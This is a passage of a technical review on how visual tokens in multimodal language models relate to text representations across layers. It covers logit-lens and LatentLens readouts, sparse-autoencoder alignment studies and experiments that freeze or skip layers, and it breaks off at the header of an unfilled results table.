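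LatentLens found 33–35% of visual tokens interpretable in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, compared with 55–62% in the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Molmo-72B reached 78%. The two lower-scoring models may represent images in a less language-like way, or the stored descriptions may suit them badly. The number of descriptions is probably not the main problem, because shrinking the store to 1% of its size in three of the smaller setups lowered the average only from 71.6% to 67.3%.

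Even the nearest stored state is often not very similar to the visual token's state. At layer 16, the best matches in the setups that combined CLIP with Llama 3 or Qwen2 fell into two groups, with cosines around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. A match with a cosine of 0.4 accounts for only 0.4² = 16% of the squared length of the visual token's state, so the word can be apt and still leave most of the state unexplained. The group with lower cosines might correspond to background patches or to something like Fan and colleagues' dead tokens.

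When Krojer and colleagues retrained the same setup from a different random starting point, the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of the five best words were the same. Replacing the three-layer projector with a single linear map changed the share by just 0.2 points, which fits Merullo and colleagues' results with a linear map.

### Early visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers

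Because LatentLens stores text states from several layers, it can also indicate which text layers a visual token resembles. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input usually matched text from the middle layers rather than the earliest ones, a pattern they call the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and the SigLIP encoder, most matches for tokens at the input came from layer 8 of 32 (relative depth 0.25). With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16 of 28 (0.57), whichever layer the visual state came from.

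The six finished models also showed a leap, though in Qwen2-VL-7B it reached only layer 4 of 28 (0.14 of its depth). From layer 1 on, that model's visual states mostly matched text from their own layer. The layer numbers are approximate because the store covers only layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. A match at layer 8 could represent any layer between about 5 and 12.

The leap helps explain why input embeddings perform poorly in some models. Input embeddings represent words before the language model has used any context, whereas a CLIP vector already contains information from the whole image. By the middle layers, text states also contain context, so they are more comparable to CLIP vectors.

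Visual states also change direction slowly. Krojer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each state and the input vector at the same position. In the frozen-model setups, the similarity for visual states often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers. For text, it usually fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL-7B, however, whose language model had also changed during training, the similarity for visual states fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the whole model.

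The group attributes the small drift to the context that visual tokens already carry. The tokens' large norms probably also contribute. Small drift is compatible with a late rise in the logit lens. At a cosine of 0.8, the state has turned 37 degrees from its original direction, and its component perpendicular to that direction is 0.6 times as long as the whole state. Even a smaller turn can change the highest-scoring word, as in the clock example.

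During training, visual tokens became readable in the earliest layers first, which also counts against the idea that readability must build up through the layers. For OLMo with CLIP, after 1,000 of 12,000 steps, 67% of tokens at the input and layer 1 were interpretable with LatentLens, but only 17% in deeper layers. By step 6,000, about 75% were interpretable in both groups. The language model was frozen throughout, so the projector first learned to produce readable tokens and only later learned to produce tokens that stayed readable as the model processed them.

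### Words from inside the image encoder

If visual tokens are already partly word-like when they reach the language model, some of the processing that makes them so must happen earlier. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for this processing in LLaVA-1.5-7B's image encoder. They cut the encoder off after a chosen layer, passed that layer's output through the usual projector and language model, and applied the logit lens at language-model layer 25 of 32 (relative depth 0.78). They chose layer 25 because it produced the most object names on 500 images from GQA. They then printed the highest-scoring word in each cell of the 24×24 grid and called the result a token map.

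When only the first few encoder layers were used, the maps consisted mostly of punctuation and spaces. In a sample of 50 images, words for local properties, such as "fur" and "yellow", became more common from encoder layer 5 and peaked around layer 15 of 24 (0.63). After that, object names such as "bear" and "rock" replaced them. This suggests that the encoder detects colours and textures first and groups them into objects later.

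The cut makes this result less certain. LLaVA's projector was trained on output from near the end of the encoder, so an early layer might contain the object in a form the projector can't translate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training a projector for each layer would be more rigorous. They argue that the existing projector can probably handle early layers, because each encoder layer adds to the output of the ones before it, so the final output includes what the early layers produced. But a sum of all the layers can differ greatly from its first few terms, so the projector may still fail to translate output from early layers.

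As a check, they used token maps to answer questions from POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in a picture. If the object's name or a synonym appeared anywhere in the map, they counted that as a yes. Accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing until about encoder layer 12 and then rose. With the whole encoder, the maps were almost as accurate as LLaVA's normal answers. They conclude that the maps faithfully represent how the model recognises objects, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the two methods get the same questions right or use the same information.

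Even complete token maps contain many cells with punctuation or the word "in". Whether these positions are empty is possible to test by deleting them. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict each token's eventual word directly from the projector's output. They then used the predictions to shorten the visual input to the language model:

| Change to LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual input | Reduction in visual tokens | GQA | TextVQA |
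|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60.5 | 45.0 |
| Merge neighbouring tokens that have the same word | 28% | 61.3 | 43.2 |
| Merge, and delete tokens whose word is punctuation | 58% | 60.1 | 35.0 |

Deleting the punctuation tokens lowered the score on GQA by only about one point compared with merging alone, but lowered it by eight on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. Some of these tokens must have carried information about letters or words that the readout did not detect. An uninformative word is therefore weak evidence that a token is empty, especially when the task involves fine detail.

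### What late readability implies

When the logit lens starts to return object names in the late layers, those layers have turned some visual states towards the unembedding rows for the right words. LatentLens often finds related words at the same positions from the input onward, so the logit lens result doesn't show when the concept first appeared. At least in the frozen-model setups, much of the apparent late link between image and language is a late change in the form of content that already resembled text.

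Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the content LatentLens identified affects what a model says. Interpretable tokens evidently don't guarantee a good description, either. Setups with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, had about as many interpretable tokens as those with CLIP or SigLIP, but their captions scored only 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the others.

A readout called the Jacobian lens comes closer to the question of use. It comes from the research behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). For each layer, it estimates how a small change to the state alters what the model goes on to produce, averages this over many inputs into a matrix J_l, and applies the matrix before the unembedding:

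score(v) = u_v·(J_l h)

A small 2026 test applied this lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 39 photographs that contained no lamp. The model said yes every time it was asked whether there was a lamp. But at the visual positions, the word "lamp" had a median rank of 111 out of 32,000, compared with 16 for the names of objects that were present and around 430 for absent objects that the question didn't mention. The plain logit lens also separated present from absent objects, so the extra matrix wasn't necessary for this result.

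In this test, the question came before the image, so the visual states could depend on it. This probably explains why naming the lamp improved its rank. When the prompt asked which of two objects was in the picture, the model chose correctly in 77 of 78 trials. So the visual states held usable evidence about the objects, but the model answered yes to the yes-or-no question regardless.

In the same test, swapping the "dog" and "cat" components of the states, at somewhat more than their natural strength, made the model describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping the components for two unrelated words had no effect. This is evidence that such directions can influence the answer. But the edits covered both the image and the prompt, so they don't show that the model normally uses the directions at visual positions. The test covered only 13 kinds of object.

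*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a larger scale, from 6,074 photographs tested with LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its method, VELens, applies the logit lens to the patches of a marked object and ranks the correct word against its competitors. To test for a red traffic light, VELens calculates the share of other colour words that rank below "red". Comparing words in this way makes the method less sensitive to words that score highly everywhere. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, then combines the scores from all layers.

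Even with one method, the layer at which visual content became readable depended on the model and the property. The signal generally grew towards the upper layers, but in Qwen2.5-VL an object's material was already readable in the early layers, while its colour and name became much clearer near the last layer. In LLaVA-1.6, evidence for the object's name increased more gradually.

When the models answered questions about colour, material or shape incorrectly, evidence for the right answer was usually present. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that it was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% that allow for mistakes by their classifier. The classifier had an advantage because the researchers had marked where the object was, while the models had to find the right patches themselves.

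Increasing the models' attention from the text positions to the marked object at every layer corrected 25.2% of the errors where VELens had found the evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The intervention therefore helped about twice as often when the content of the object's patches was readable, but even then about three-quarters of the errors remained.

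## Matching visual tokens to features learned from text

The readouts in the previous section match a visual state to a word. A sparse autoencoder allows a more detailed comparison, because it describes the state as a sum of several features and researchers can train one for each layer. If an autoencoder trained on text also describes visual states well, those states probably resemble text at that layer, but a poor description is harder to interpret.

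### How a sparse autoencoder describes a state

The encoder turns a state x into feature values z, most of them zero, and the decoder uses them to weight the features' directions in the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second term, the sum of the feature values, penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The dictionary has several times as many features as the state has dimensions, so it can include directions as specific as "dog".

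A state can contain a feature learned from text and still have a large reconstruction error. For example, suppose each state has only three numbers, and a dictionary learned from text has two features, "dog" at (1, 0, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1, 0). Ignoring biases, the autoencoder reconstructs the text state (3, 0, 0) exactly, with a dog value of 3. For the visual state (3, 1, 4), it produces a dog value of 3 and a grass value of 1, so the reconstruction is (3, 1, 0). The dog value is the same as for the text state, but the squared error is 16, or 62% of the visual state's squared length.

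The features have no names, so researchers usually label each one by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, publishes such labels for several models.

Training a full set of autoencoders takes a lot of compute. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released one for every layer of Google's text models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Training them took about 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. Reusing a set takes very little compute, and in the frozen-model setup each layer's autoencoder remains a fixed reference for how that layer represents text.

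Lieberum and colleagues trained their autoencoders mainly on the base models, but the multimodal experiments use the instruction-tuned versions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested both versions of Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the model's states with the autoencoders' reconstructions raised its prediction loss on ordinary text by 0.863 in the base version and 0.886 in the instruction-tuned one, so the autoencoders fit both almost equally well.

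### Alignment around layer 18 of 26 in a frozen Gemma

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and trained only a linear projector between them, first on image-caption pairs and then on LLaVA-1.5's instruction examples. The model receives 256 visual tokens per image. It is weak, answering 39.6% of GQA questions correctly compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but its score of 72.6% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, shows that it does use the image.

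The group applied Gemma Scope's autoencoder at each layer and calculated three measures. Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between a visual state v_i and its reconstruction:

E_l = (1/N) Σ ‖v_i − SAE_l(v_i)‖²

Sparsity is the average share of the dictionary's features that are active:

S_l = (1/N) Σ (number of non-zero features for v_i) / (dictionary size)

Both measures used 5,000 examples from the instruction data. If visual states activate about as many features as text does, that is evidence that they fit the dictionary.

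The third measure, description match, used 1,000 examples to test whether the active features were related to the image. The researchers discarded features that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used for labelling. They then took the three strongest remaining features across all 256 visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the image. For comparison, they gave Gemma a text-only version of each example, with the written answer in place of the image.

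All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, a relative depth of 0.69. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual states are misaligned with the language model's features in earlier layers and fully mapped onto them by this one. They also argue that the logit lens could not have shown this, because it is suited only to late layers.

That objection does not apply to LatentLens, which found most visual tokens interpretable from the input onward. The disagreement therefore needs another explanation.

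### LLaMA never aligns, but still uses the image

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements with three language models and three image encoders, again training only a linear projector. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they also found late alignment, though they placed it near the end of the network. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the visual states never aligned. The visual states' reconstruction error stayed high and their description match stayed low at every layer, and they activated far more features than text did.

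The unaligned LLaMA model could still answer questions about images. With CLIP, it scored 41.3% on GQA and 76.3% on POPE. The Gemma 2B model, whose visual states did align, scored 43.0% and 81.6% with the same encoder. LLaMA's POPE score is well above guessing, so a language model can extract visual information from states that its text autoencoders represent poorly at every layer. Misalignment may still reduce accuracy, since Gemma 2 9B, which is closer to LLaMA in size, reached 49.6% on GQA.

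The autoencoders could also explain the difference between Gemma and LLaMA. The LLaMA experiments used a separate set, Llama Scope, with a different dictionary size and training procedure. Krojer and colleagues tested nine frozen-model setups, some with Llama 3, and LatentLens found most of their visual tokens interpretable at every layer. The two studies' models differ, but they are similar enough to make it doubtful that LLaMA's visual states have little in common with text.

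### What a high reconstruction error can mean

The length of the states could account for part of the error. If an autoencoder reconstructs the same proportion of every state, doubling a state's length quadruples its squared error. In the three-number example, halving the visual state to (1.5, 0.5, 2) lowers the error from 16 to 4, but the reconstruction still misses 62% of the squared length. Visual states tend to be longer than text states, so their raw errors could be larger even if the autoencoder captured the same proportion of both.

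The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for this:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average state. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) used FVU for autoencoders trained directly on image encoders, partly because of high-norm tokens. For the 336-pixel version of CLIP, FVU was 0.115 over all tokens but only 0.028 for the outlier tokens. If one of those outliers were ten times as long as an ordinary token, its raw error would be about 24 times as large, even though the autoencoder had captured a greater share of it.

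Length also affects sparsity. Gemma Scope's autoencoders set a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold, and a longer state pushes more features over their thresholds. The high error and many active features in the early layers could therefore partly reflect the length of the visual tokens. If so, both measures would move closer to their values for text as the lengths became more similar, even if the content had not changed. Length affects description match less, but longer tokens can still largely determine which three features are strongest in an image.

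Another possible cause is that each autoencoder was trained only on text states from its own layer. The Mid-Layer Leap suggests that a visual state at layer 2 could resemble text states from layer 16. Such a state would be language-like, but the layer-2 autoencoder would probably reconstruct it poorly because it wasn't trained on similar states. The error would fall at later layers, once the text states there resembled the visual ones. Applying layer 16's autoencoder to visual states from layer 2 would test this explanation.

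More generally, an autoencoder can fail on any input unlike its training data. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, provide evidence from LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. They trained autoencoders on a mixture of image and text states at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of 32 (relative depths 0.25 to 0.75), using 1.2 million captioned images. They then replaced some of the model's states with reconstructions while it answered multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced only the states at visual positions. Replacing the states at every position reduced accuracy almost to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

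Rajaram and colleagues think the text reconstructions failed because the autoencoders had learned mainly from captions and simple instructions, while the test used more complex questions. Those questions are still language, so a failed reconstruction does not prove that a state is unlike language. The good result for images also needs some caution, because accuracy in a late layer would stay high if the model no longer relied on the visual states.

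Learning features from both image and text states avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, and the results still suggest more sharing in later layers. Rajaram and colleagues showed expert raters the images and texts that activated a sample of features. The raters described each set separately, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. The share of features they labelled multimodal grew with depth. This supports part of Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion, although the increase was gradual. A feature that responds only to images may still represent something that text represents with a different feature.

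### Dictionaries built from multimodal states

Before these experiments, *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) used learned dictionaries to find multimodal concepts. It built a separate small dictionary for each of eight words, including "dog", "bus" and "cake". Its main captioning model combined a frozen CLIP encoder with OPT-6.7B, a frozen 32-layer language model, and compressed each image into ten visual tokens.

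For "dog", they collected images that the model captioned with that word and whose human captions also contained it. They took the state from layer 31 (0.97) at the position where the model was about to write "dog". With one state per column of a matrix Z, they looked for 20 concept directions U and non-negative strengths V that minimised

‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁

Like an autoencoder's loss, this method favors accurate reconstruction and few active concepts, but it has no encoder. To describe a concept, the researchers listed the five images where it was strongest and the words the unembedding scored highest.

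The concepts were called multimodal because both their images and their words made sense. The words are less surprising than the images, since all the states were taken just before the model wrote "dog". The dictionary can divide dogs into kinds or settings, but it describes a text position late in the model, after the information has left the visual positions.

The same limit applies to the main multimodal experiment by Olson and colleagues. They trained an autoencoder on middle-layer states recorded while LLaVA-1.5 captioned ImageNet photographs. To get text features, they asked LLaVA questions such as "What is a clock?" without an image. To get image features, they showed it an image of a clock, asked for a description that didn't mention the class, and recorded the features active in its response. For almost every class they examined, the strongest 1% of text features overlapped with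 the strongest 1% of image features.

Olson and colleagues call this a qualitative observation that needs further validation. The image features come from LLaVA's written description, so some of the overlap could arise because both responses are text about clocks. Other shared features might be active in almost any description. Comparing the text about clocks with descriptions of unrelated photographs would show how much of the overlap is specific to clocks.

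Their patch maps do cover the visual positions. At layer 6 (0.19), the main active regions were the same as at the projector output, with some additional active patches. They interpret this as visual features persisting through the early layers. But they trained a separate autoencoder at each point, so the maps show that activity stayed in similar places, not that the same features were active.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, extend the method from single concepts to groups of them. They train an ordinary autoencoder on a model's states and, at the same time, a second one on the first one's decoder directions. If w_j is the direction for "truck" and w_k the direction for "jeep", the second autoencoder can reconstruct both with a shared "vehicle" feature. Its loss has the usual form, with directions in place of states:

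loss_2 = (1/n) Σ (‖w_j − ŵ_j‖² + λ_2 ‖f_j‖₁)

where f_j holds the second-level feature values for w_j. To score a group, they average the image embeddings that go with each of its features and calculate how similar the averages are. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the mean score on COCO was 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the best alternative. The score doesn't penalise duplicates, so a group of nearly identical features would do very well.

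These experiments provide little evidence about where concepts sit. Zhao and colleagues took the states from the image encoder for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and from the language model only for LLaVA, at layer 39 of 40 (0.98). The scores also use only images, so they can't show whether a group of features responds to text about vehicles. The steering test was also in Qwen3-VL's encoder. Strengthening all the features in a group made the intended concept appear in 71% of captions, compared with 11% without steering. This shows that the encoder's features can influence the caption, but not whether they share a form with language.

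### Training the projector to use text features

Kravets and colleagues also asked whether early alignment was possible if the projector was trained for it. Their method, VISTA, adds the autoencoders' reconstruction error to the usual loss on the answer:

loss = loss_answer + (1/|M|) Σ E_l, summed over the layers l in M

M is the set of layers where the extra term applies, normally the first five. The language model and autoencoders stay frozen, so training can lower the error only by changing the projector's output.

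With this loss, visual states matched text in reconstruction error and sparsity from the first layer, in LLaMA and both Gemma models. Training directly minimised the reconstruction error in those layers, so the lower error is not independent evidence of shared meaning. The projector could also lower the raw error somewhat by producing shorter vectors.

Description match is a better test because the training loss did not include it. In Gemma 2 2B with the DINOv2 encoder, the match rate rose about threefold on average across layers, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 1,000 examples. LLaMA reached similar rates. The match rate was 0.63 on familiar kinds of image and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings and other pictures unlike the mostly photographic training data. Visual tokens can therefore match features well in the early layers, and late alignment results at least partly from how researchers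 usually train the projector.

The effect on GQA accuracy depended on the language model:

| Language model | CLIP, without → with the added loss | I-JEPA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 43.0 → 41.0 | 40.5 → 39.2 | 43.5 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.6 → 44.2 | 44.9 → 42.4 | 47.4 → 47.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.3 → 44.5 | 39.6 → 44.5 | 41.0 → 51.6 |

I-JEPA is an encoder trained to predict the content of hidden parts of an image. Accuracy rose with every encoder in LLaMA, where alignment had been absent, and fell in both Gemma models, sometimes only slightly. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the added loss acts as a useful constraint in some larger models, but that a small model may lack the capacity to satisfy both goals. The Gemma results show that closer agreement with text features doesn't necessarily make visual tokens more useful.

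### Whether the features are at the right patches

In a picture of a cat, a "cat" feature can be active at a patch of wall rather than at the cat. To test for this, Kravets and colleagues used projectors trained with the added loss and took the strongest features at each layer for 380 COCO images. They kept the features whose labels named an object in the picture and checked whether the token where each feature was most active lay inside that object's bounding box.

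| Encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

These scores don't correct for chance. If a box covers a fifth of the image, a random token would fall inside it 20% of the time, so CLIP's 0.201 may be little better than chance.

Kravets and colleagues attribute the differences to how the encoders were trained. CLIP learns to match whole images with captions, which does little to encourage keeping each patch's content in place. DINOv2's training also rewards a good representation of local content. This probably explains much of the gap, but CLIP's score rose to 0.642 with Gemma 2 9B, even though the frozen encoder produced the same vectors. CLIP's output must therefore have contained some information about location, and the low scores depend partly on how the projector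 and language model used it.

High-norm tokens might contribute. With CLIP, the most active tokens across all layers came from only about five positions per image, compared with about eight for I-JEPA and nine for DINOv2. Earlier work on register tokens suggests that a few high-norm tokens carry information about the whole scene. If so, the strongest features for an object would appear at those tokens even when the object is elsewhere in the picture.

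### Removing and replacing an object

If visual tokens really use text features, changing those features should change what the model describes. Kravets and colleagues tested this on 100 COCO photographs in which the target object covered 2–30% of the image. At the patches inside the object's box, they subtracted the autoencoder's direction for the object or added the direction for another:

v_removed = v − 10 d_object, v_replaced = v + 10 d_new

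The edit adds a concept's direction to image patches in the first three layers of Gemma or the first two of LLaMA. In one example, adding the "dog" direction to the patches over a cat made the model describe a dog sitting on a couch with a pillow.

A language model graded each result. An unsuccessful edit scored 0, a successful one that introduced invented details scored 1, and a successful one without them scored 2. Replacement counted as successful only if the new object appeared and the old one disappeared. The control used the same edits with a projector trained without the added loss. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B:

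| Encoder | Removal, control | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, control | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |

With DINOv2, the difference was large and also appeared in the other language models. In LLaMA, the removal score rose from 0.00 to 1.29 and the replacement score from 0.02 to 1.56. With CLIP, the added loss made Gemma 2B's scores slightly worse, so a good fit to the text autoencoders was not enough for local editing. The edits also require the chosen patches to contain the right content.

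VISTA with DINOv2 scored 35% higher on removal and 47% higher on replacement than the best methods that edit features in the image encoder. Its advantage on removal came almost entirely from introducing fewer false details. It removed the object from 96 of 100 descriptions, compared with 95 for the best encoder method, but 47 of its descriptions had no invented details, compared with 11. About half of VISTA's removals still introduced something false. For example, when the researchers removed the cat from the couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf. Replacement is a more convincing test than removal because a damaged state could easily make a word disappear but is unlikely to produce the right new object.

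The control might have failed because the edit was too small, even if the model could read the text direction at those positions. The edit had a strength of 10 with both projectors, but visual tokens trained without the added loss may have much larger norms, and the same edit changes the direction of a larger vector less. Scaling each edit to the norm of the state would show whether the edit was too small or the model could not read the direction.

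Rajaram and colleagues' results make it less likely that edit size alone explains the difference. They varied the strength of their edits in the ordinary LLaVA-NeXT, and directions taken from text still steered visual tokens no better than random ones, while directions calculated from images worked. VISTA's success with text directions therefore probably depends on its additional training, so it is weak evidence that ordinary LLaVA-style models use the same directions for images and text in their early layers.

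## How much visual tokens change with depth, and whether the late changes matter

Readouts and autoencoders compare visual states with words or with features learned from text, so their results depend on the chosen words or features. Researchers can avoid that dependence by comparing visual states with each other, or with text states from the same model. By most of these measures, visual states change little after the early layers. Small changes can still affect the answer, so several groups have frozen, swapped or removed visual states to test whether the model needs the later changes.

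### Image and text states occupy separate cones

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, made an early comparison of this kind in Vicuna-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5's language model. They froze the language model and trained only the networks that supply it with images, video or audio. After each layer, they averaged the image token states and the text token states separately, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages.

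The average states for different images were similar to each other, as were those for different texts. The similarity between image and text averages was only about 0.1 in one setup and 0.15 in a version of LLaVA-1.5. Image and text states therefore occupy separate narrow cones of directions, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

States in a narrow cone can still hold very different content. Suppose each state has three numbers, and the first is 10 for every image patch. A cat patch is (10, 1, 0) and a dog patch is (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, almost entirely because of the shared 10. But an attention head whose key matrix ignores the first number receives only (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

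Shukor and Cord found that the gap between image and text states in their models never closed, but the states became more similar with depth. They call this implicit multimodal alignment because no term in the training loss directly rewards it. The alignment was stronger inside the layers than in the residual stream, and similarity was highest just after attention, at 0.45 and 0.58 for the two setups. Each layer's output is small compared with the state it is added to, so layers can push image and text in similar directions while the states stay far apart.

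Some of this similarity may have nothing to do with content. Wang and colleagues' noise experiment showed that feed-forward layers push all states towards a few common directions, and averaging over positions emphasises whatever they share. Shukor and Cord also found that models with greater image-text similarity scored better on benchmarks, but both rose during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

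The group also ranked weights by their importance for each kind of input, using a score that combines the size of the weight with the size of its inputs. They kept the top 50% or 70% and measured the overlap between tasks (shared weights divided by all weights in either set). The overlap was 0.69 between two image question tests and 0.65 between images and plain captions. Random sets would have an overlap of 0.33 at 50% and 0.54 at 70%. The score raises the overlap because it includes each weight's size, which is the same for every task, so the overlap is weak evidence that images and text use the same computations.

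### Four measures of change

The simplest measure of change is the cosine similarity between a token's state at one layer and its state one layer later. A value of 1 means the layer did not change the state's direction.

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, used three others. For matrix entropy, let Z_l be a matrix with one row for each visual state after layer l. They calculate

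K_l = Z_lᵀZ_l / tr(Z_lᵀZ_l), S_l = −Σ λ_i log λ_i, effective rank = exp(S_l)

where λ_i are the eigenvalues of K_l, which sum to one. Each eigenvalue is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along one direction. If two directions have half each, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it falls to about 1.4. Low entropy therefore means that a few directions dominate.

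Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of directions needed to describe how neighbouring states differ. If states varied only with a lamp's brightness and angle, their intrinsic dimension would be 2, even though each state consists of 4,096 numbers.

Trajectory curvature is the average angle between successive updates:

v_l^(i) = z_(l+1)^(i) − z_l^(i), C_l = (1/N) Σ arccos( v_l^(i)·v_(l−1)^(i) / (‖v_l^(i)‖ ‖v_(l−1)^(i)‖) )

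Here z_l^(i) is the state at position i after layer l. An angle of 0° means two consecutive layers moved the state in the same direction, 90° means their updates were unrelated, and 180° means the second update pointed in the opposite direction to the first.

| Measure | What it describes | A change it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between adjacent layers | How far one layer turns a state | A change in length alone |
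| Matrix entropy and effective rank | How many directions share the states' squared length | A rotation of all states together |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many directions of local variation there are | A rotation of all states together |
| Trajectory curvature | Whether successive updates point the same way | The size of the updates |

### A stable shape can hide changing content

Ghosh and colleagues applied the last three measures to LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using images from BLINK, a test of visual perception. After a short adjustment in the early layers, the visual states' entropy stayed within a narrow band, their effective rank and intrinsic dimension levelled off, and their curvature became nearly constant. The text states' entropy and intrinsic dimension kept rising and falling, and their curvature was larger and more variable, especially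 in the intermediate layers. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that later layers mostly preserve and refine visual information, while text continues to change substantially.

The three measures describe the shape of the set of states, which can stay the same while the form of the content changes. If a layer rotated every visual state from a direction that the unembedding can't decode to the output direction for the right word, entropy and intrinsic dimension would not change. Constant curvature also doesn't mean that the states have stopped moving, since a point moving around a circle follows a path of constant curvature.

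Matrix entropy also depends heavily on the states with the largest norms. If 100 states have equal norms and are all at right angles, the effective rank is 100. Making one state's norm ten times as large reduces the effective rank to about 20, even though the other 99 states are unchanged. LLaVA's few high-norm tokens could therefore keep the entropy steady while the ordinary tokens change.

An average over all positions can also understate how much the tokens with image content change, because it includes dead tokens. Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA's dead tokens hardly changed at any layer, while the other visual tokens changed substantially.

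### How small turns can matter

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, measured how similar states are between adjacent layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 500 examples from its instruction data. The similarity was at least 0.92 for visual states throughout the model. They interpret this as saturation, meaning that each deep layer barely changes the visual states.

A cosine of 0.92 is still a turn of 23 degrees. Over several layers, the total change depends on the directions of the turns. If each layer turned the state this much in a new, unrelated direction, its similarity to the starting state would fall to 0.92¹⁰ = 0.43 after ten layers. If all the turns went the same way, the state would be roughly at right angles to its starting direction after four. If each turn reversed the one before, the state would end up where it began. The slow drift that Krojer and colleagues measured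 in frozen-model setups suggests that the real total is often much smaller than in the first two cases.

The large norms of visual tokens explain part of the high similarity. Fan and colleagues scaled LLaVA's visual tokens down to a hundredth of their original norm before passing them to the language model. The early layers then changed them about as much as text tokens, but the model understood images less well. The model had never been trained on visual tokens with such small norms, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that early processing is harmful.

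Jha and Kim (2026), in *CAPA*, tested directly whether small turns matter. In most layers, the similarity between each visual state before and after the feed-forward layer was above 0.96, a turn of less than about 16 degrees. They then skipped the feed-forward computation in the layers with the highest similarity, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B were layers 2–5 and 22–29 of 32 (relative depths 0.06–0.16 and 0.69–0.91). That model's score fell from 63.0 to 58.1 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, and from 28.9 to 22.5 on MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet fell from 61.8 to 49.3.

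When Jha and Kim instead multiplied each of the 4,096 numbers in a LLaVA state by its own fixed factor, which they calculated from 500 images, MMBench recovered to 61.3 and MM-Vet to 26.9. So the skipped layers made an important change even though they barely altered the states' direction, and much of that change was a simple rescaling, the same for every image.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShortV*, argue that cosine similarity is a poor guide because it ignores where a layer is in the model. A small change in an early layer can affect every later layer, while the same change near the end has few chances to affect the output. Their alternative, Layer Contribution, freezes the visual states in one layer and measures how much the model's prediction changes:

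LC_l = KL(p, p_l)

Here p is the original model's next-word probabilities, p_l is the probabilities when visual states are frozen in layer l, and KL is a standard measure of how much the two differ. Compared with KL, cosine similarity consistently made the early layers of LLaVA-1.5 look less important and the deep layers more important. The last layer's contribution for visual tokens was exactly zero because no later layer attends to them.

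### Most short answers survive with older visual states

In both the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, every layer contributed less through visual tokens than through text. For visual tokens, the middle layers mattered most. Yuan and colleagues then froze visual states in the layers with the lowest contributions. In those layers, text positions could still attend to the image, but the visual states skipped both attention and the feed-forward computation. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B without any retraining:

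| Layers with frozen visual states (of 32) | GQA | MMBench | Captions (CIDEr, Flickr30K) |
|---|---|---|---|
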